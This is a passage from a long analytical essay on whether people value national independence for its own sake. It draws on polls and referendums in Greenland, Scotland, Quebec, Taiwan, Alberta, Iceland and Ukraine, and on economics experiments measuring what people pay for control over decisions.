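Agneman's survey also included an experiment, in which interviewers told randomly chosen respondents about Greenland's fiscal deficit before asking how they would vote. *How economic expectations shape preferences for national independence* (Agneman 2022) found that this made them 43 per cent more likely to oppose independence. Among those not told, 40 per cent supported independence and 30 per cent opposed it, according to Lund University. If the 43 per cent is an increase on that 30, opposition rose to about 43 per cent, which would exceed support even if no supporters changed sides. Part of the effect came from pessimists becoming more likely to vote, rather than from people changing their minds.

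Only people with personal ties to Denmark reacted to the information. The others changed neither their expectations nor their votes. If they had come to expect a loss and still supported independence, that would have been good evidence that people knowingly accept a loss for it. But they may have distrusted the information, which resembles what Danish politicians tell them.

Greenland's own governments have faced the price one responsibility at a time. The 2009 law lets them take over further responsibilities from Denmark, such as policing and the courts, but they must then pay for them. Kuupik Kleist, who was prime minister when the law came into force, complained to SWP (2021), a Berlin research institute, that Greenland had the right to take over 32 responsibilities and had taken over only one in ten years. He thought many people liked to talk about independence but not to work for it.

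That may be unfair, because a country with the population of a small town cannot easily find its own judges and air-traffic inspectors. But these choices involved real money, and Greenland's politicians nearly always kept it. The one responsibility they took on was oversight of natural resources, which might bring in revenue.

Voters seem to share their caution. In the March 2025 election the Democrats, who want to build up the economy before leaving Denmark, came first with 30 per cent. Naleraq, the party that wants to leave soonest, came second with 25 per cent.

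### The American offer

In January 2026 Greenlanders heard that they might gain money by leaving Denmark rather than lose it. RTÉ's *Trump administration mulls payments to sway Greenlanders to join US*, which carries a Reuters report, describes White House officials discussing payments of between $10,000 and $100,000 to each Greenlander to persuade them to secede and perhaps join the United States, as President Donald Trump wanted.

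Later that month the pollster Sune Steffen Hansen surveyed 610 adults in Greenland. Reyner (2026) reports that 76 per cent opposed joining the United States and 16 per cent did not know. This does not by itself show that three-quarters of Greenlanders turned down a fortune to run their own affairs.

But it is not clear that people would have been better off taking the money. A payment of $100,000 invested at 4 per cent would earn $4,000 a year, while the Danish grant is worth $11,000 a year per person. If spent instead, the $100,000 would replace the grant for about nine years, and a payment of $10,000 would replace it for less than one. Nobody had made a formal offer or explained who would run the hospitals afterwards.

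Greenlanders have universal health care and free education up to university, and they would expect to be worse off with the American versions. In Hansen's poll, only 3 per cent thought well of American welfare programmes and 59 per cent thought badly of them, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. Denmark's foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, told Fox News there was no chance the United States would pay for a Scandinavian welfare system in Greenland, since it had not introduced one at home. So a Greenlander who cared only about her income and her mother's nursing home could well have refused too.

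She would also have been rejecting one outside power while keeping another. TRT World's *Overwhelming majority of Greenlanders oppose becoming part of US* reports that in the 2025 poll, 55 per cent preferred Danish citizenship and 8 per cent American. The prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, was also comparing two foreign governments when he said in January 2026 that Greenland would choose Denmark if it had to choose. More than half of Hansen's respondents worried that the United States might send troops to take the island. Their answers are good evidence that people dislike threats but reveal little about what anyone would give up for self-rule.

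The threat receded in September 2026, when the three governments agreed that the United States could reopen two old bases. *Greenland residents still distrustful of Donald Trump despite military deal*, a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post, found that many residents were relieved but still distrusted Washington. The wish for independence outlasted the crisis. Political Wire's *Greenlanders Still Seek Independence After U.S. Deal* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that a commission is mapping the legal steps and should finish early in 2027.

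Danish money has not bought much affection, however. *Ny analyse* (Jørgensen 2026) reports that young Greenlanders surveyed by the Danish Youth Council regarded Denmark as important to their lives and their future, but did not feel that Danes treated them as equals in a shared community. Isaiah Berlin described this wish to be recognised as an equal. People can resent being denied that recognition and still choose to stay with Denmark.

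### Five hundred pounds a year

The Scottish Social Attitudes survey did name a sum. In 2011 its interviewers asked Scots how they would feel about independence if it made everyone £500 a year better off, and how they would feel if it made everyone £500 a year worse off. In the first case 65 per cent were in favour and 24 per cent against. In the second, 21 per cent were in favour and 66 per cent against. Assuming that anyone who would accept independence at a loss would also accept it at a gain, the answers divide Scots like this:

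| Answer | What independence was worth to them a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In favour even if £500 worse off | £500 or more | 21% |
| In favour if £500 better off, but not if £500 worse off | Between minus £500 and £500 | 44% |
| Against even if £500 better off | Less than minus £500 | 24% |
| No clear view if £500 better off | Unknown | 11% |

£500 a year was about 2 per cent of a full-time wage. Around a third of Scots in the same survey supported independence when interviewers mentioned no price, so about a third of those supporters would have given it up to save less than £10 a week. When interviewers repeated the questions in 2013, about half of Scots supported independence if they would gain £500 and about 15 per cent if they would lose it, both lower than before.

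Yet 45 per cent of voters chose independence a year later, in 2014. Campaigning may have persuaded some people that self-rule was worth a sacrifice, but Yes voters could also have believed Alex Salmond's forecast. The gap between 15 and 45 per cent is roughly what we would expect if most of them thought they were giving up nothing.

The £500 question has its own weaknesses. It supposes that everyone would be worse off, by a total of more than £2.5 billion a year across Scotland, so a well-paid solicitor might say no out of concern for her poorer neighbours rather than for her own income. A respondent might also take the £500 loss as a sign that the new government would be incompetent, and so be rejecting bad government as well as a smaller income.

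Quebecers have also wanted independence more when they expected to lose less by it. In 1995, 49.4 per cent voted for sovereignty, but the question included an offer of a new economic and political partnership with Canada, and many Yes voters expected to keep using the Canadian dollar. In *What Did Quebeckers Want?*, François Yale and Claire Durand compared polls taken between 1976 and 2008 and found more support for sovereignty with an association or partnership than for outright separation. An association would have meant somewhat less self-rule but also smaller losses, and on balance it attracted people.

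The cost of independence is also uncertain. A voter who expects to lose £500 on average might face a small chance of ruin and a good chance of losing nothing. Richard Nadeau, Pierre Martin and André Blais (1999), in *Attitude towards Risk-Taking and Individual Choice in the Quebec Referendum on Sovereignty*, found that people's general attitude to risk affected how they intended to vote. Two Quebecers could therefore value self-rule equally and agree on its likely cost, but vote differently because one is more cautious, and that person's No would look like indifference to self-rule.

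In October 2026 the Parti Québécois won the provincial election on a promise to hold another referendum. But the political scientist Daniel Béland told the Associated Press (2026) that support for sovereignty was still only about 30 per cent, which is historically low, and he attributed the victory to a vote split among several parties. The party's leader, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, says he will wait until Trump has left office to hold the referendum. Even a committed separatist seems to think that timing matters, and that it is harder to persuade voters to create a small new state next to a threatening neighbour.

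### Taiwan and the price of war

China claims Taiwan and threatens to use force if it formally declares independence, so an ordinary poll cannot distinguish people who don't want independence from people who want it but fear a war. In the 1990s the sociologist Naiteh Wu tried to separate these groups by asking whether Taiwan should become independent if it could still have peaceful relations with China, and whether it should unite with China if the two had similar economic, social and political conditions.

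The Taiwan National Security Survey, which the political scientist Emerson Niou directs, has used similar questions since the early 2000s and added the case in which declaring independence makes China attack. Usually seven or eight people in ten favour independence if China would not attack, and about three in ten still favour it if China would. So almost half the population wants independence, but not if it meant war.

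The three in ten are hard to take at face value. A larger share of Taiwanese say they would accept an invasion for independence than the share of Scots who said they would accept a loss of £500. Taiwanese may well care more about independence than Scots do, but some probably doubt that China would attack, and others may want to sound resolute when a pollster calls.

Taiwan also governs itself already. It elects its president and parliament and has its own army, so a declaration of independence would mainly change its name and legal status. People who refuse to risk war for those changes may still be willing to fight for their current government.

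Wu's question about unification is about self-rule itself, and it comes closer than any other in these surveys to holding the results of unification and separation equal. In the 1990s more than half of Taiwanese said they would accept unification if China were as rich and as free as Taiwan. By the late 2010s only about a third did. Most would rather not join China even under those conditions, and if they took the question literally, their reason can't be lower wages or the loss of elections.

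Respondents may not have taken the premise of a democratic China literally, since it is hard to imagine, and Beijing's record on its promises to Hong Kong made it harder. Even in a democratic China, 23 million Taiwanese would be a small minority among 1.4 billion people. Like the annexed Libyans in Anna Stilz's example, they could vote but would usually be outvoted. A Taiwanese could therefore reject unification because she expected policies that suited her less, which is the heterogeneity cost again.

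If part of the change over twenty years reflects a growing attachment to self-rule, then the direct value of self-rule (b) is not fixed, and it may grow as people get used to having a government of their own.

### Alberta and Iceland vote

Separatists in Alberta, Canada's main oil province, made the unusual promise that independence would make people richer. CityNews' *Albertans back remaining in Canada in historic referendum vote* (2026) reports their argument that ending federal taxes and regulation would spur economic growth. Their opponents warned of uncertainty, debt and the cost of services that the federal government now provides.

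On 19 October 2026 Albertans could vote to remain in Canada or to hold a second, binding referendum on leaving. With 84 per cent of voting areas reporting, the unofficial count was 75 per cent for remaining and 25 per cent for the second referendum, according to KJZZ's *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026). A vote for the second referendum did not commit Alberta to leaving, and some people chose it only as a protest. Shawn Campbell, a voter in Edmonton, told reporters that he did not want Alberta to leave but wanted Ottawa to know that Albertans were unhappy.

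So three-quarters of voters turned down even a cheap, reversible step towards independence that came with a promise of lower taxes. Many presumably did not believe the promise and were rejecting what they expected to be a loss. Others may have believed it and still preferred Canada. Independence had a negative value for these voters, who would have had to be paid to accept it.

This does not mean Albertans are indifferent to self-rule. Most of them evidently regard Canada's institutions as their own, so they already have self-rule, and a separate Alberta would only move it to a smaller group. Trump's threats to annex Canada helped rally them to Canada. A wish for self-rule can keep a country together as well as divide it, depending on which group people identify with.

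Iceland is an independent state that has to decide how much of its independence to pool with other countries. On 29 August 2026 it voted on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union, and NPR's *Icelanders vote 'no' to talks aimed at joining the EU* (2026) reports that 52.8 per cent said no. Even after a yes vote, Iceland would have held a second referendum on any agreement before joining.

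Icelanders therefore declined to find out the terms. Someone who cared only about money would normally want to know them before refusing. But a No voter might have feared that the government would not stop the talks once they had begun, or that the talks would occupy the government for years.

Fishing explains much of the result. Iceland sent gunboats against British trawlers in the Cod Wars, which ended in 1976, and control of the fishing grounds has been a national symbol ever since. But fish is also the country's largest export, so Icelanders who vote to keep fishing out of EU control may be defending a principle, their income or, as is often the case in fishing towns, both. Greenland left the European Community in 1985 over the same issue, and then sold Europeans the right to fish in its waters.

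Iceland's prime minister, Kristrún Frostadóttir, estimates that the country already follows about three-quarters of the European Union's rules. It does so as a member of the European Economic Area, which gives it access to the single market but no vote on the market's laws. In Stilz's terms, membership of the Union would have given Icelanders a share in making rules they now merely take, but a majority still said no. They may have thought that 400,000 people would have too small a voice to matter, or they may value the legal form of independence more than actual influence.

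### Territories that chose not to leave

Many small territories could probably have become independent by now if their people had wanted it. In 2024 Puerto Ricans voted on whether to become a US state, an independent country, or a sovereign country with a negotiated association with the United States. Of those who marked one of the three options, about 59 per cent chose statehood, 30 per cent association and 12 per cent independence. Independence would put at risk a large flow of federal money and the right to live on the US mainland.

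But statehood is also a way to gain self-rule. Puerto Ricans are American citizens, yet those who live on the island cannot vote for president and have no voting member in Congress. Statehood would let them help choose the government that rules them, so a vote for it might come from the same wish as a vote for independence.

Mayotte, a French island off East Africa, is the territory that most plainly rejected independence. When France asked the people of the Comoro Islands in 1974 whether they wanted independence, about 95 per cent of voters overall said yes, but on Mayotte about 64 per cent said no. In 1976 more than 99 per cent of Mayotte's voters chose to remain French. The island is now several times richer per head than the independent Comoros, so in hindsight its vote looks like a good choice.

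In the 1970s, though, the gap in income was much smaller, and leaders on Mayotte campaigned largely against rule by the other islands. The colonial capital had moved from Mayotte to Moroni, on Grande Comore, taking jobs and status with it. Many voters seem to have seen both the French and the other islanders as strangers, and to have preferred rule from distant France to rule by their neighbours after independence.

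Tokelau, three atolls in the Pacific with about 1,500 people, has voted twice on governing itself in free association with New Zealand. About 60 per cent voted for it in 2006 and about 64 per cent in 2007. Both votes fell short of the two-thirds majority Tokelau had set, the second by 16 ballots. New Zealand had promised to continue its aid, so a clear majority chose self-government when it had almost no visible price. Some who voted no worried that New Zealand would gradually lose interest in a country that was no longer its own.

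The six Dutch Caribbean islands have had the most opportunities to become independent. Dutch governments were encouraging independence by the 1970s, and Suriname accepted it in 1975, after a large part of its population had moved to the Netherlands. Aruba agreed to a 1996 date for independence but later had it cancelled. When the other five islands voted on their future between 2000 and 2005, independence won 14 per cent of the vote on Sint Maarten, about 5 per cent on Curaçao and less than 1 per cent on each of the other three.

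Wouter Veenendaal and Gert Oostindie (2018), in *Head versus Heart*, surveyed people on all six islands to find out why. Most wanted to stay in the Kingdom for practical reasons, such as security, economic support and a Dutch passport, but many also resented Dutch interference. Veenendaal and Oostindie call this a conflict between head and heart. In the economists' model, these islanders may well have a positive b, but they stay because what they would lose by leaving is larger.

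Newfoundland went further and gave up the prospect of independence. It had been a self-governing dominion like Canada until it ran out of money in the Depression, and from 1934 a commission appointed by London governed it. In 1948 its people could have restored their own government, but 52.3 per cent voted to join Canada, after a campaign in which supporters of joining had emphasised Canadian family allowances. On an earlier ballot, about one voter in seven had voted to keep the commission.

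### How much people would pay

Between a fifth and two-fifths of people in Greenland, Scotland and Taiwan said they would accept some loss for independence, though a 2013 Scottish figure was lower. The typical person in Greenland would pay roughly nothing for it, and the typical person in Scotland would pay less than £500 a year.

These sums are tiny compared with the average loss of 24 per cent of income that Reynaerts and Vanschoonbeek estimated for new states after ten years. At that rate a Greenlander would lose about $14,000 a year, and a Scot earning £25,000 in 2011 would have lost £6,000. None of these surveys found majority support for independence at a loss close to that size. If the peoples who became independent in the twentieth century resembled the Scots, most of them would have refused independence had they known and believed the figure.

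There is good reason to think that the peoples who became independent did not resemble the Scots. Pollsters can now question only peoples who have not left. Those who wanted independence most, or whose rulers treated them worst, have mostly gone, so the remaining ones should be willing to give up less for it on average. Greenlanders and Scots also have their own parliaments already, so they are deciding what to give up for only the last portion of self-rule. An Algerian in 1954, who had far less self-rule to start from, could have been willing to give up much more.

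Economists have long worried about hypothetical prices, which they use to value things that nobody sells, such as clean rivers. People usually say they would pay more than similar people do pay when asked for the money. The amounts they state can also change little with the size of the benefit. In a well-known American experiment of the early 1990s, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked different groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was around $80 in each case.

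People were apparently expressing concern for birds rather than paying for a particular number of them. Something similar may explain why the prospect of war deters no more Taiwanese from independence than £500 deters Scots. If so, the two-fifths of Greenlanders who say they would accept a lower standard of living may be expressing how Greenlandic they feel, and fewer of them would actually give up $11,000 of their household budget. The Brexit polls support this interpretation, since fewer people accepted economic damage once YouGov mentioned a relative's job.

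Other features of these questions also lower the measured support for independence. The interviewer states the loss exactly but doesn't describe the benefit. A Scot hears "£500 a year worse off" but nothing about, say, a Clyde without nuclear submarines, and people generally give more weight to what a question mentions. Some people will not bargain over their country. Reuters noted that the idea of paying Greenlanders risked seeming degrading to them, and a person who finds the question insulting may refuse to answer or say whatever ends the conversation.

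People may also misjudge how they would feel afterwards. The prospect of losing income is frightening partly because it is unfamiliar, but most Ukrainians who did lose income did not ask to give up independence. Similarly, few Newfoundlanders have asked to leave Canada. Most people seem to get used to whichever outcome was chosen, so it is risky to infer from their later contentment what they would have sacrificed for independence at the start.

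## Whether control is valued when outcomes are held equal

Unlike a referendum, an experiment can fix what people will get and change only who decides it. If people still pay to decide, they cannot be paying for better policies. Experimenters can also charge real money for control, whereas pollsters can only ask people how much they value it. Since about 2010 economists have run a series of such experiments, and most have found that some people will pay. But the participants were individuals deciding about small sums for themselves, so applying the results to a nation requires a further argument.

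### What people pay to decide for themselves

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, paired Swiss students, making one the "principal" and the other the "agent". The principal began with the right to choose between two projects, one better for her and one better for the agent. Whoever made the choice also decided how much effort to put in. More effort cost more but made the project more likely to succeed. The principal stated how much effort she would make if she kept the right to decide, and the minimum effort the agent would have to make for her to hand it over.

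Her answers identify two gambles that she regards as equally good, one with control and one without. Later she was shown the same gambles with no right to decide attached, and named the smallest sure sum she would take in place of each. Someone who cares only about money should name the same sum for both. On average, the gamble that principals had demanded for giving up control was worth about 17 per cent more to them than the one they gave up. For example, a principal who would sell her own gamble for £12 would refuse to hand over the decision for anything worth less than £14. The extra £2 is the value she put on control, and it can't reflect a dislike of risk, because the sums she named already account for the risk in both gambles.

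Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, asked students to estimate the odds before betting, because students might bet on themselves simply because they expected to do better than anyone else. According to their 2012 working paper of the same title, students at the University of Delaware looked for 15 seconds at each of twenty logic questions, ten from their own quiz and ten from a partner's, and estimated the chance that the person taking the quiz would get it right. They then chose between pairs of bets, one paying $20 if they answered a certain question correctly and the other paying $20 if their partner correctly answered a different one. A student who gives herself a 50 per cent chance and her partner 55 per cent, but still bets on herself, gives up $1 on average by her own estimates.

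If participants had cared only about money, their own estimates imply that they would have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time. In the published results, they bet on themselves 64.9 per cent of the time. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of her expected earnings from the bets, a loss economists call the control premium. In the working paper, this premium was between $0.62 and $1.19.

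The average does not show how many people paid nothing. Of the 69 students for whom the working paper could calculate a consistent price, 45 put no price on control under its stricter method, 18 would pay for it, and six would pay to be rid of it. Those who did pay nearly always bet on their partner once the partner's chances were more than 20 percentage points better than their own. In a larger online sample, Freundt and Herz likewise found that people value making their own choices but differ a great deal in how much.

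Some people pay for control that brings them nothing else, but many don't. The sums are also small, and someone who gives up a dollar to bet on herself in a quiz may not be willing to give up a fifth of her salary. However, Bartling and colleagues did find that principals valued control more when more money was at stake.

### Wanting to choose, or not wanting others to

A woman who pays to choose her own holiday may enjoy choosing, or she may just not want someone else to choose for her. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, tried to tell these motives apart. They define freedom as a person's preferences determining what she gets, power as her preferences determining what someone else gets, and interference as someone else's preferences determining what she gets.

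In an experiment in Cologne, one player bid for the right to pick a card, and a higher bid made her more likely to win it. If she won, she picked the best card from her own box. If she lost, her partner picked the card that was best for him from another box, and there was an even chance that it was also good for her. In one version of the game, her own box held only a single card, so winning gave her nothing to choose and only kept her partner from choosing for her.

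Players bid more than their attitudes to risk could explain. The excess was about a fifth of the difference between the best and worst payoffs, and it was about as large when the box held only one card. Neri and Rommeswinkel conclude that most people value the right to decide because they dislike interference, and that this motive best explained the behaviour of between 56 and 77 per cent of players. They suggest that it also explains the earlier experiments. But only 22 bidders played the one-card version, so a fairly strong liking for choice could have gone undetected. Attitudes to risk were also measured by a separate questionnaire, so some of the overbidding may only show that people are more cautious in an auction than on a form.

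Later experiments disagree about the motive. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) tested three possible motives in France and Japan: independence from others, power and self-reliance. People in both countries valued control, but only self-reliance had a significant effect. *The Role of Non-Interference in Preferences for Autonomy in Pay* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2020) found that most people would not pay to reduce interference when it made no difference to their results, though a minority gave up a meaningful part of their pay. *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), a doctoral thesis from Hamburg, links the value of deciding to a wish for self-determination and, when people stood to lose money, to a wish for others not to interfere. It found no significant role for a dislike of paternalism, the motive Isaiah Berlin would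 have expected.

The disagreement matters for the argument about self-rule because moving the capital from London to Edinburgh does not give people who like to rely on themselves any more self-reliance. It might satisfy people who dislike interference, if they think the government in Edinburgh interferes less.

People may also mind some kinds of interference more than others. Neri and Rommeswinkel describe an experiment by Butler and Miller in which participants decided whether to trust a partner with their winnings. Participants demanded better odds from a partner who knew what he was choosing and had something to gain than from one who chose blindly. This suggests that people object partly to being subject to someone else's purposes.

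In experiments, workers often respond badly when an employer restricts what they may do. If they simply want autonomy, they should respond just as badly when the restriction comes from a third party who gains nothing by it. *Third-Party vs. Second-Party Control* (2015) found that they did not. This may mean that people object to control only by those who profit from it, in which case a disinterested ruler would meet little resistance. But workers may also resent a third party's rules just as much and have nobody suitable to punish, since slacking would hurt an employer who did nothing wrong.

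People also approve of freedom when they give up nothing for it. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options that other people might have. An overwhelming majority gave some weight to freedom for its own sake. This is evidence of what people think is good, but participants had no reason to consider what they would give up for freedom, because the options were for others.

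### Rules that a group chooses for itself

All these experiments concern one person's control over her own results. In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman let groups vote on a rule, which is closer to politics.

In one experiment, 276 students at Brown University played a prisoner's dilemma for points worth money, in changing pairs within groups of four. If both players cooperated, each got 50 points, and if neither did, each got 40. A player who cheated a cooperative partner got 60 and left the partner with 10. After ten rounds, most had stopped cooperating. Each group then voted on whether to fine anyone who cheated a cooperator, which would cut the 60 points to 48.

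Sometimes the computer followed the vote. At other times it ignored the vote and imposed or withheld the fine at random, and told the players so. Groups that vote for a fine may contain more cooperative people, so comparing groups would be misleading. Dal Bó and colleagues instead compared people who had cast the same vote and now faced the same fine, and differed only in who had decided on it. These are the shares who cooperated in the next round:

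| How the player had voted | Group's vote imposed the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

Cooperating was still risky under the fine. It earns 2 points more than cheating if the partner cooperates, but 30 points less if the partner doesn't. A player who cares only about her own points should therefore cooperate only if she is about 94 per cent sure that her partner will. Supporters of the fine were much more willing to take that risk when their own group had adopted the fine.

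Nobody paid for the vote, so the experiment doesn't measure willingness to pay. But it does show a problem with measuring the direct value of self-rule (b) by holding policies fixed, because the same law may work better when the people under it chose it. Dal Bó and colleagues cite studies finding that farmers more often obeyed irrigation rules they had made themselves, and that Swiss cantons with more direct democracy had less tax evasion. If a people wants its own government because citizens will pay their taxes to it, it wants self-rule as a means, even if the tax code stays the same.

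The effect may not extend far. *The Democracy Effect* reanalyses the Brown data by another method and confirms the result, but finds nothing similar in an experiment where people did a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. Voting perhaps helps mainly where people need to trust each other. Losing a fair vote also did not, at first, make the players who had voted against the fine more cooperative, although they had as much say as the winners. Every nation has many people in their position, and for them collective self-rule has to mean something other than getting their way.

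### Ukraine's choices under invasion

In July 2022, five months into Russia's full-scale invasion, Janina Dill, Marnie Howlett and Carl Müller-Crepon questioned 1,160 Ukrainians in a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Each package described a strategy for the war and its likely consequences over the next three months. The packages differed in how much territory Ukraine would hold, whether it would keep its political autonomy or have a government under Russian control, how many soldiers and civilians would die, and how likely a Russian nuclear strike was.

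Because the features varied independently, the researchers could see how much each one affected people's choices. In an ordinary poll, someone may say "fight on" because they want the territory back or because they expect few deaths. In this study, they might have to choose between a package in which Kyiv is free and many people die and one in which Russia controls Kyiv and far fewer die.

*At Any Cost* reports that Ukrainians strongly preferred packages that kept the country's autonomy and restored its territory, including Crimea and the Donbas, even when concessions would have reduced deaths or the risk of a nuclear strike. Most would not accept a government controlled by Russia in exchange for any reduction on offer. This seems to confirm Anna Stilz's prediction of an outcry against annexation, though the annexer in her example was benevolent.

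The experiment varied who would govern Ukraine, but it could not hold the quality of government equal, because no Ukrainian in July 2022 would have believed in a package that offered Russian rule with honest courts and no reprisals. Ukrainians had seen the bodies in the streets of Bucha after the Russian army left that spring, and had heard of detention and torture in occupied towns and of children taken to Russia. Some would have expected to be arrested or shot under a puppet government. A person who refused Russian rule almost whatever the consequences may have cared only about her family's safety.

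The title is also slightly too strong. The packages covered only three months. Someone willing to bear heavy losses until October might not be willing to bear them for four years, and later surveys suggest that many Ukrainians were not. In May 2022 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that 82 per cent of Ukrainians rejected giving up any territory under any circumstances, while 10 per cent would accept it for peace. By December 2024, 51 per cent rejected it and 38 per cent would accept it. In 2022 Gallup found 73 per cent in favour of fighting until victory. By the summer of 2025 only 24 per cent were, and 69 per cent wanted negotiations as soon as possible.

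Willingness to concede land was not willingness to be governed from Moscow. When the Kyiv institute described possible settlements in 2025, about three-quarters rejected Russia's terms, which would have cut back Ukraine's army and its freedom to choose allies as well as its territory. About as many could live with a settlement that left Russia holding the occupied land without recognition, provided that Ukraine got security guarantees and stayed on course for the European Union. So after three years of war, most people would trade territory but not political independence. (These surveys leave out people living under occupation, and mostly those who have fled abroad, who may feel differently.)

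That is a better sign of attachment to self-rule than the answers of 2022, since people had by then shown that they did make trade-offs. It still isn't a clean sign, because an army and foreign guarantees also protect people from a second invasion. Many of the same Ukrainians were also keen to join the European Union and follow rules made partly in Brussels, so they had no objection to sharing power with foreigners who had not attacked them.

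### Offers that make things worse

If people value self-rule as they value other goods, a large enough payment should at least soften their resistance to losing it. The anthropologist Scott Atran, the psychologist Jeremy Ginges and their colleagues found cases where payment hardened resistance instead.

In a study published in 2007, researchers put hypothetical peace deals to about 600 Israeli settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, over 500 Palestinian refugees and about 700 Palestinian students. Each deal would have required them to give up something that many of them held sacred, such as land for the settlers, the right of return for the refugees and sovereignty over Jerusalem for the students. The researchers counted something as sacred to people who said it would be wrong to give it up whatever the benefits. Nearly half the settlers took this view of the land.

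The researchers randomly assigned participants one of three versions of the deal. The first offered peace in return for the concession, and the second offered peace and substantial money or aid. In the third, which included no money, the other side offered peace and also gave up something it held sacred. People who held the value sacred were angrier when money was offered than when it wasn't, and more inclined to support violence against the deal. The third version made them less angry, although it brought them no material gain. People who disliked the concession but did not consider it sacred tended to find the deal more acceptable when it included money.

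These answers would not fit on a demand curve like those economists draw for umbrellas or clean rivers, because people became less willing to sell when offered more money. They cast some doubt on attempts to express the value of self-rule in pounds. They may also explain why talk of paying Greenlanders to leave Denmark was so unpopular in Greenland.

The settlers, refugees and students may have been angry because an offer of money from an enemy insulted them, so their anger does not show that they valued these things for themselves. A widow who is offered £10,000 for her husband's medals may throw the buyer out even if she had been planning to give them to a museum, because his offer shows what he thinks of her. This would explain why a gesture that required sacrifice from the other side helped, since it showed respect, which Berlin thought was what people wanted.

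Things can also become sacred quickly. In 2010 Morteza Dehghani, Atran, Ginges and others reported that somewhat more than one in ten Iranians treated their country's nuclear programme as sacred, and that offers of economic benefits made this group more hostile to a deal. Iran's leaders had linked the programme to national independence within a few years. A refusal to bargain over something therefore shows how strongly people feel about it now, but is weak evidence of whether they first valued it as a means to something else.

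Finally, these people were reacting to hypothetical deals. It is easier to report anger at a deal than to keep refusing one, and the Ukrainian surveys suggest that some people who rule out a deal in the first year of a war will consider one in the third.

### From "I decide" to "we decide"

A citizen of a large nation has almost no control over its decisions, and independence gives her hardly any more. The control premium, which is what people will pay to control their own results, therefore may not explain why peoples fight for independence.

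Suppose a region with 4 million voters leaves a state with 40 million. To be generous, imagine that every other voter decides by tossing a coin, so that close results are as common as they could reasonably be. With N voters, the chance that one person's vote settles an election is then about:

√(2/πN)

This comes to 1 in 2,500 in the new state and 1 in 8,000 in the old one. Independence therefore increases her control by less than three hundredths of a percentage point. Suppose that national policy affects her by £10,000 a year, and that she would pay 15 per cent of the stake for complete control, the top of the range Owens and colleagues found. If the value of control is proportional to the amount she has, the increase is worth about 40 pence a year to her. Since real voters don't vote by tossing coins, the true figure is probably much lower.

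Dislike of interference is no better an explanation. Neri and Rommeswinkel define interference as other people's preferences determining what a person gets. If Scotland became independent, the preferences of several million other Scots, rather than tens of millions of other Britons, would determine what a woman in Glasgow gets. She would still face interference, unless she somehow didn't see her fellow Scots as *other* people.

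She may well see them that way. A football supporter says "we won" without having played, and a citizen can say "we decided" after being outvoted. If she identifies with the nation, its decisions count as partly hers in a way that foreigners' decisions do not. Stilz's "makers" regard their state in much the same way. A taste for deciding for oneself may add something, but identification with a group must explain most of why she values self-rule.

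Experiments show that people can come to identify with a group on very slight grounds. Around 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues told schoolboys in Bristol that they were grouping them by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then divided money between two anonymous others, one from each group. The boys favoured their own group, and many chose a smaller sum for it if that left the other group further behind. They had probably thought little about Kandinsky before, had never met as groups, and gained nothing personally from their choices.

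People also hold on to a share in a group's decision when it gives them almost no control over the outcome. When Werner Güth and Hannelore Weck-Hannemann offered students money to give up their vote in an election, many refused sums far larger than one vote's effect on the result could be worth to them.

When people value self-rule because they identify with their nation, however, they may want something other than control. The students in Delaware wanted their own answers to count, while a nationalist may want only that the people in charge belong to her nation. A home-grown dictator, like the bully in Berlin's example, can satisfy that wish without giving anyone else control over anything. The laboratory evidence on control therefore supports the claim that national self-rule is valued for itself much less than it first seems to. It shows that people can value a way of deciding apart from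 its results, which makes it more plausible that nations do too, but it does not measure how much nations value it.

The state people identify with can also change. In March 1991 a majority of Ukrainian voters were willing to keep Ukraine inside a reformed Soviet Union, but most Ukrainians now identify with the Ukrainian state. An attachment that can grow to include 40 million strangers might grow further or shrink, so nobody can predict from its strength today which government people will regard as their own in fifty years.

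### A defence against being exploited?

People may care so much whether the strangers who govern them belong to their own nation because rule by outsiders was usually bad. Over most of history, a group that fell under another's power could expect to lose its land and food, and often its daughters. Groups whose members hated the prospect would have resisted harder and survived more often. Their descendants might have inherited this hatred through genes or learned it from their parents, and either way they would feel it without calculating the likely harm. On this view, people who seem to value self-rule for itself have inherited an old defence against exploitation.

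The idea is plausible, but this evidence for it is indirect. In 2007 Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles published simulations in which generosity within a group and hostility to outsiders evolved together through war, though neither was likely to spread alone. Simulations show only what could have happened. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm has argued that hunter-gatherers widely combine to mock, disobey or even kill men who try to dominate them, but those men came from inside the group, so this isn't direct evidence of resistance to rule by outsiders.

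If people want self-rule as a defence, they should want control most when the other party could gain at their expense, and least when interests agree. Some of the evidence fits. People demanded better odds from partners with purposes of their own, and Ukrainians shunned Moscow while seeking closer ties with Brussels. But Neri and Rommeswinkel point out that the Swiss principals valued the decision more when the agent's interests were closer to theirs, and so when they had less to fear from him. In the Delaware quiz, some people paid for control even though their partners had no conflict of interest with them and did not know that anyone was betting on them.

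A supporter of the account can reply that the defence is crude and operates even when it isn't needed, as a visitor to a zoo may jump back from a snake behind glass. That may be true, but then the account no longer predicts that people will stop preferring control when there is no danger, and an observer cannot distinguish the defence from valuing control for itself. The account is easier to test on peoples than on quiz partners, because it implies that resistance to foreign rule should weaken after a few generations of fair treatment, and should weaken faster if the response is mostly learned.

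Even if the account is right, people could still value self-rule for itself, because how a desire arose is a separate question from what it is a desire for. Parents love their children because ancestors who did so left more descendants, but few parents love them as a means to having descendants. Similarly, a person with an inherited aversion to foreign rule would resist a kind foreign ruler as sincerely as a cruel one, and forecasts of her behaviour should take this into account.

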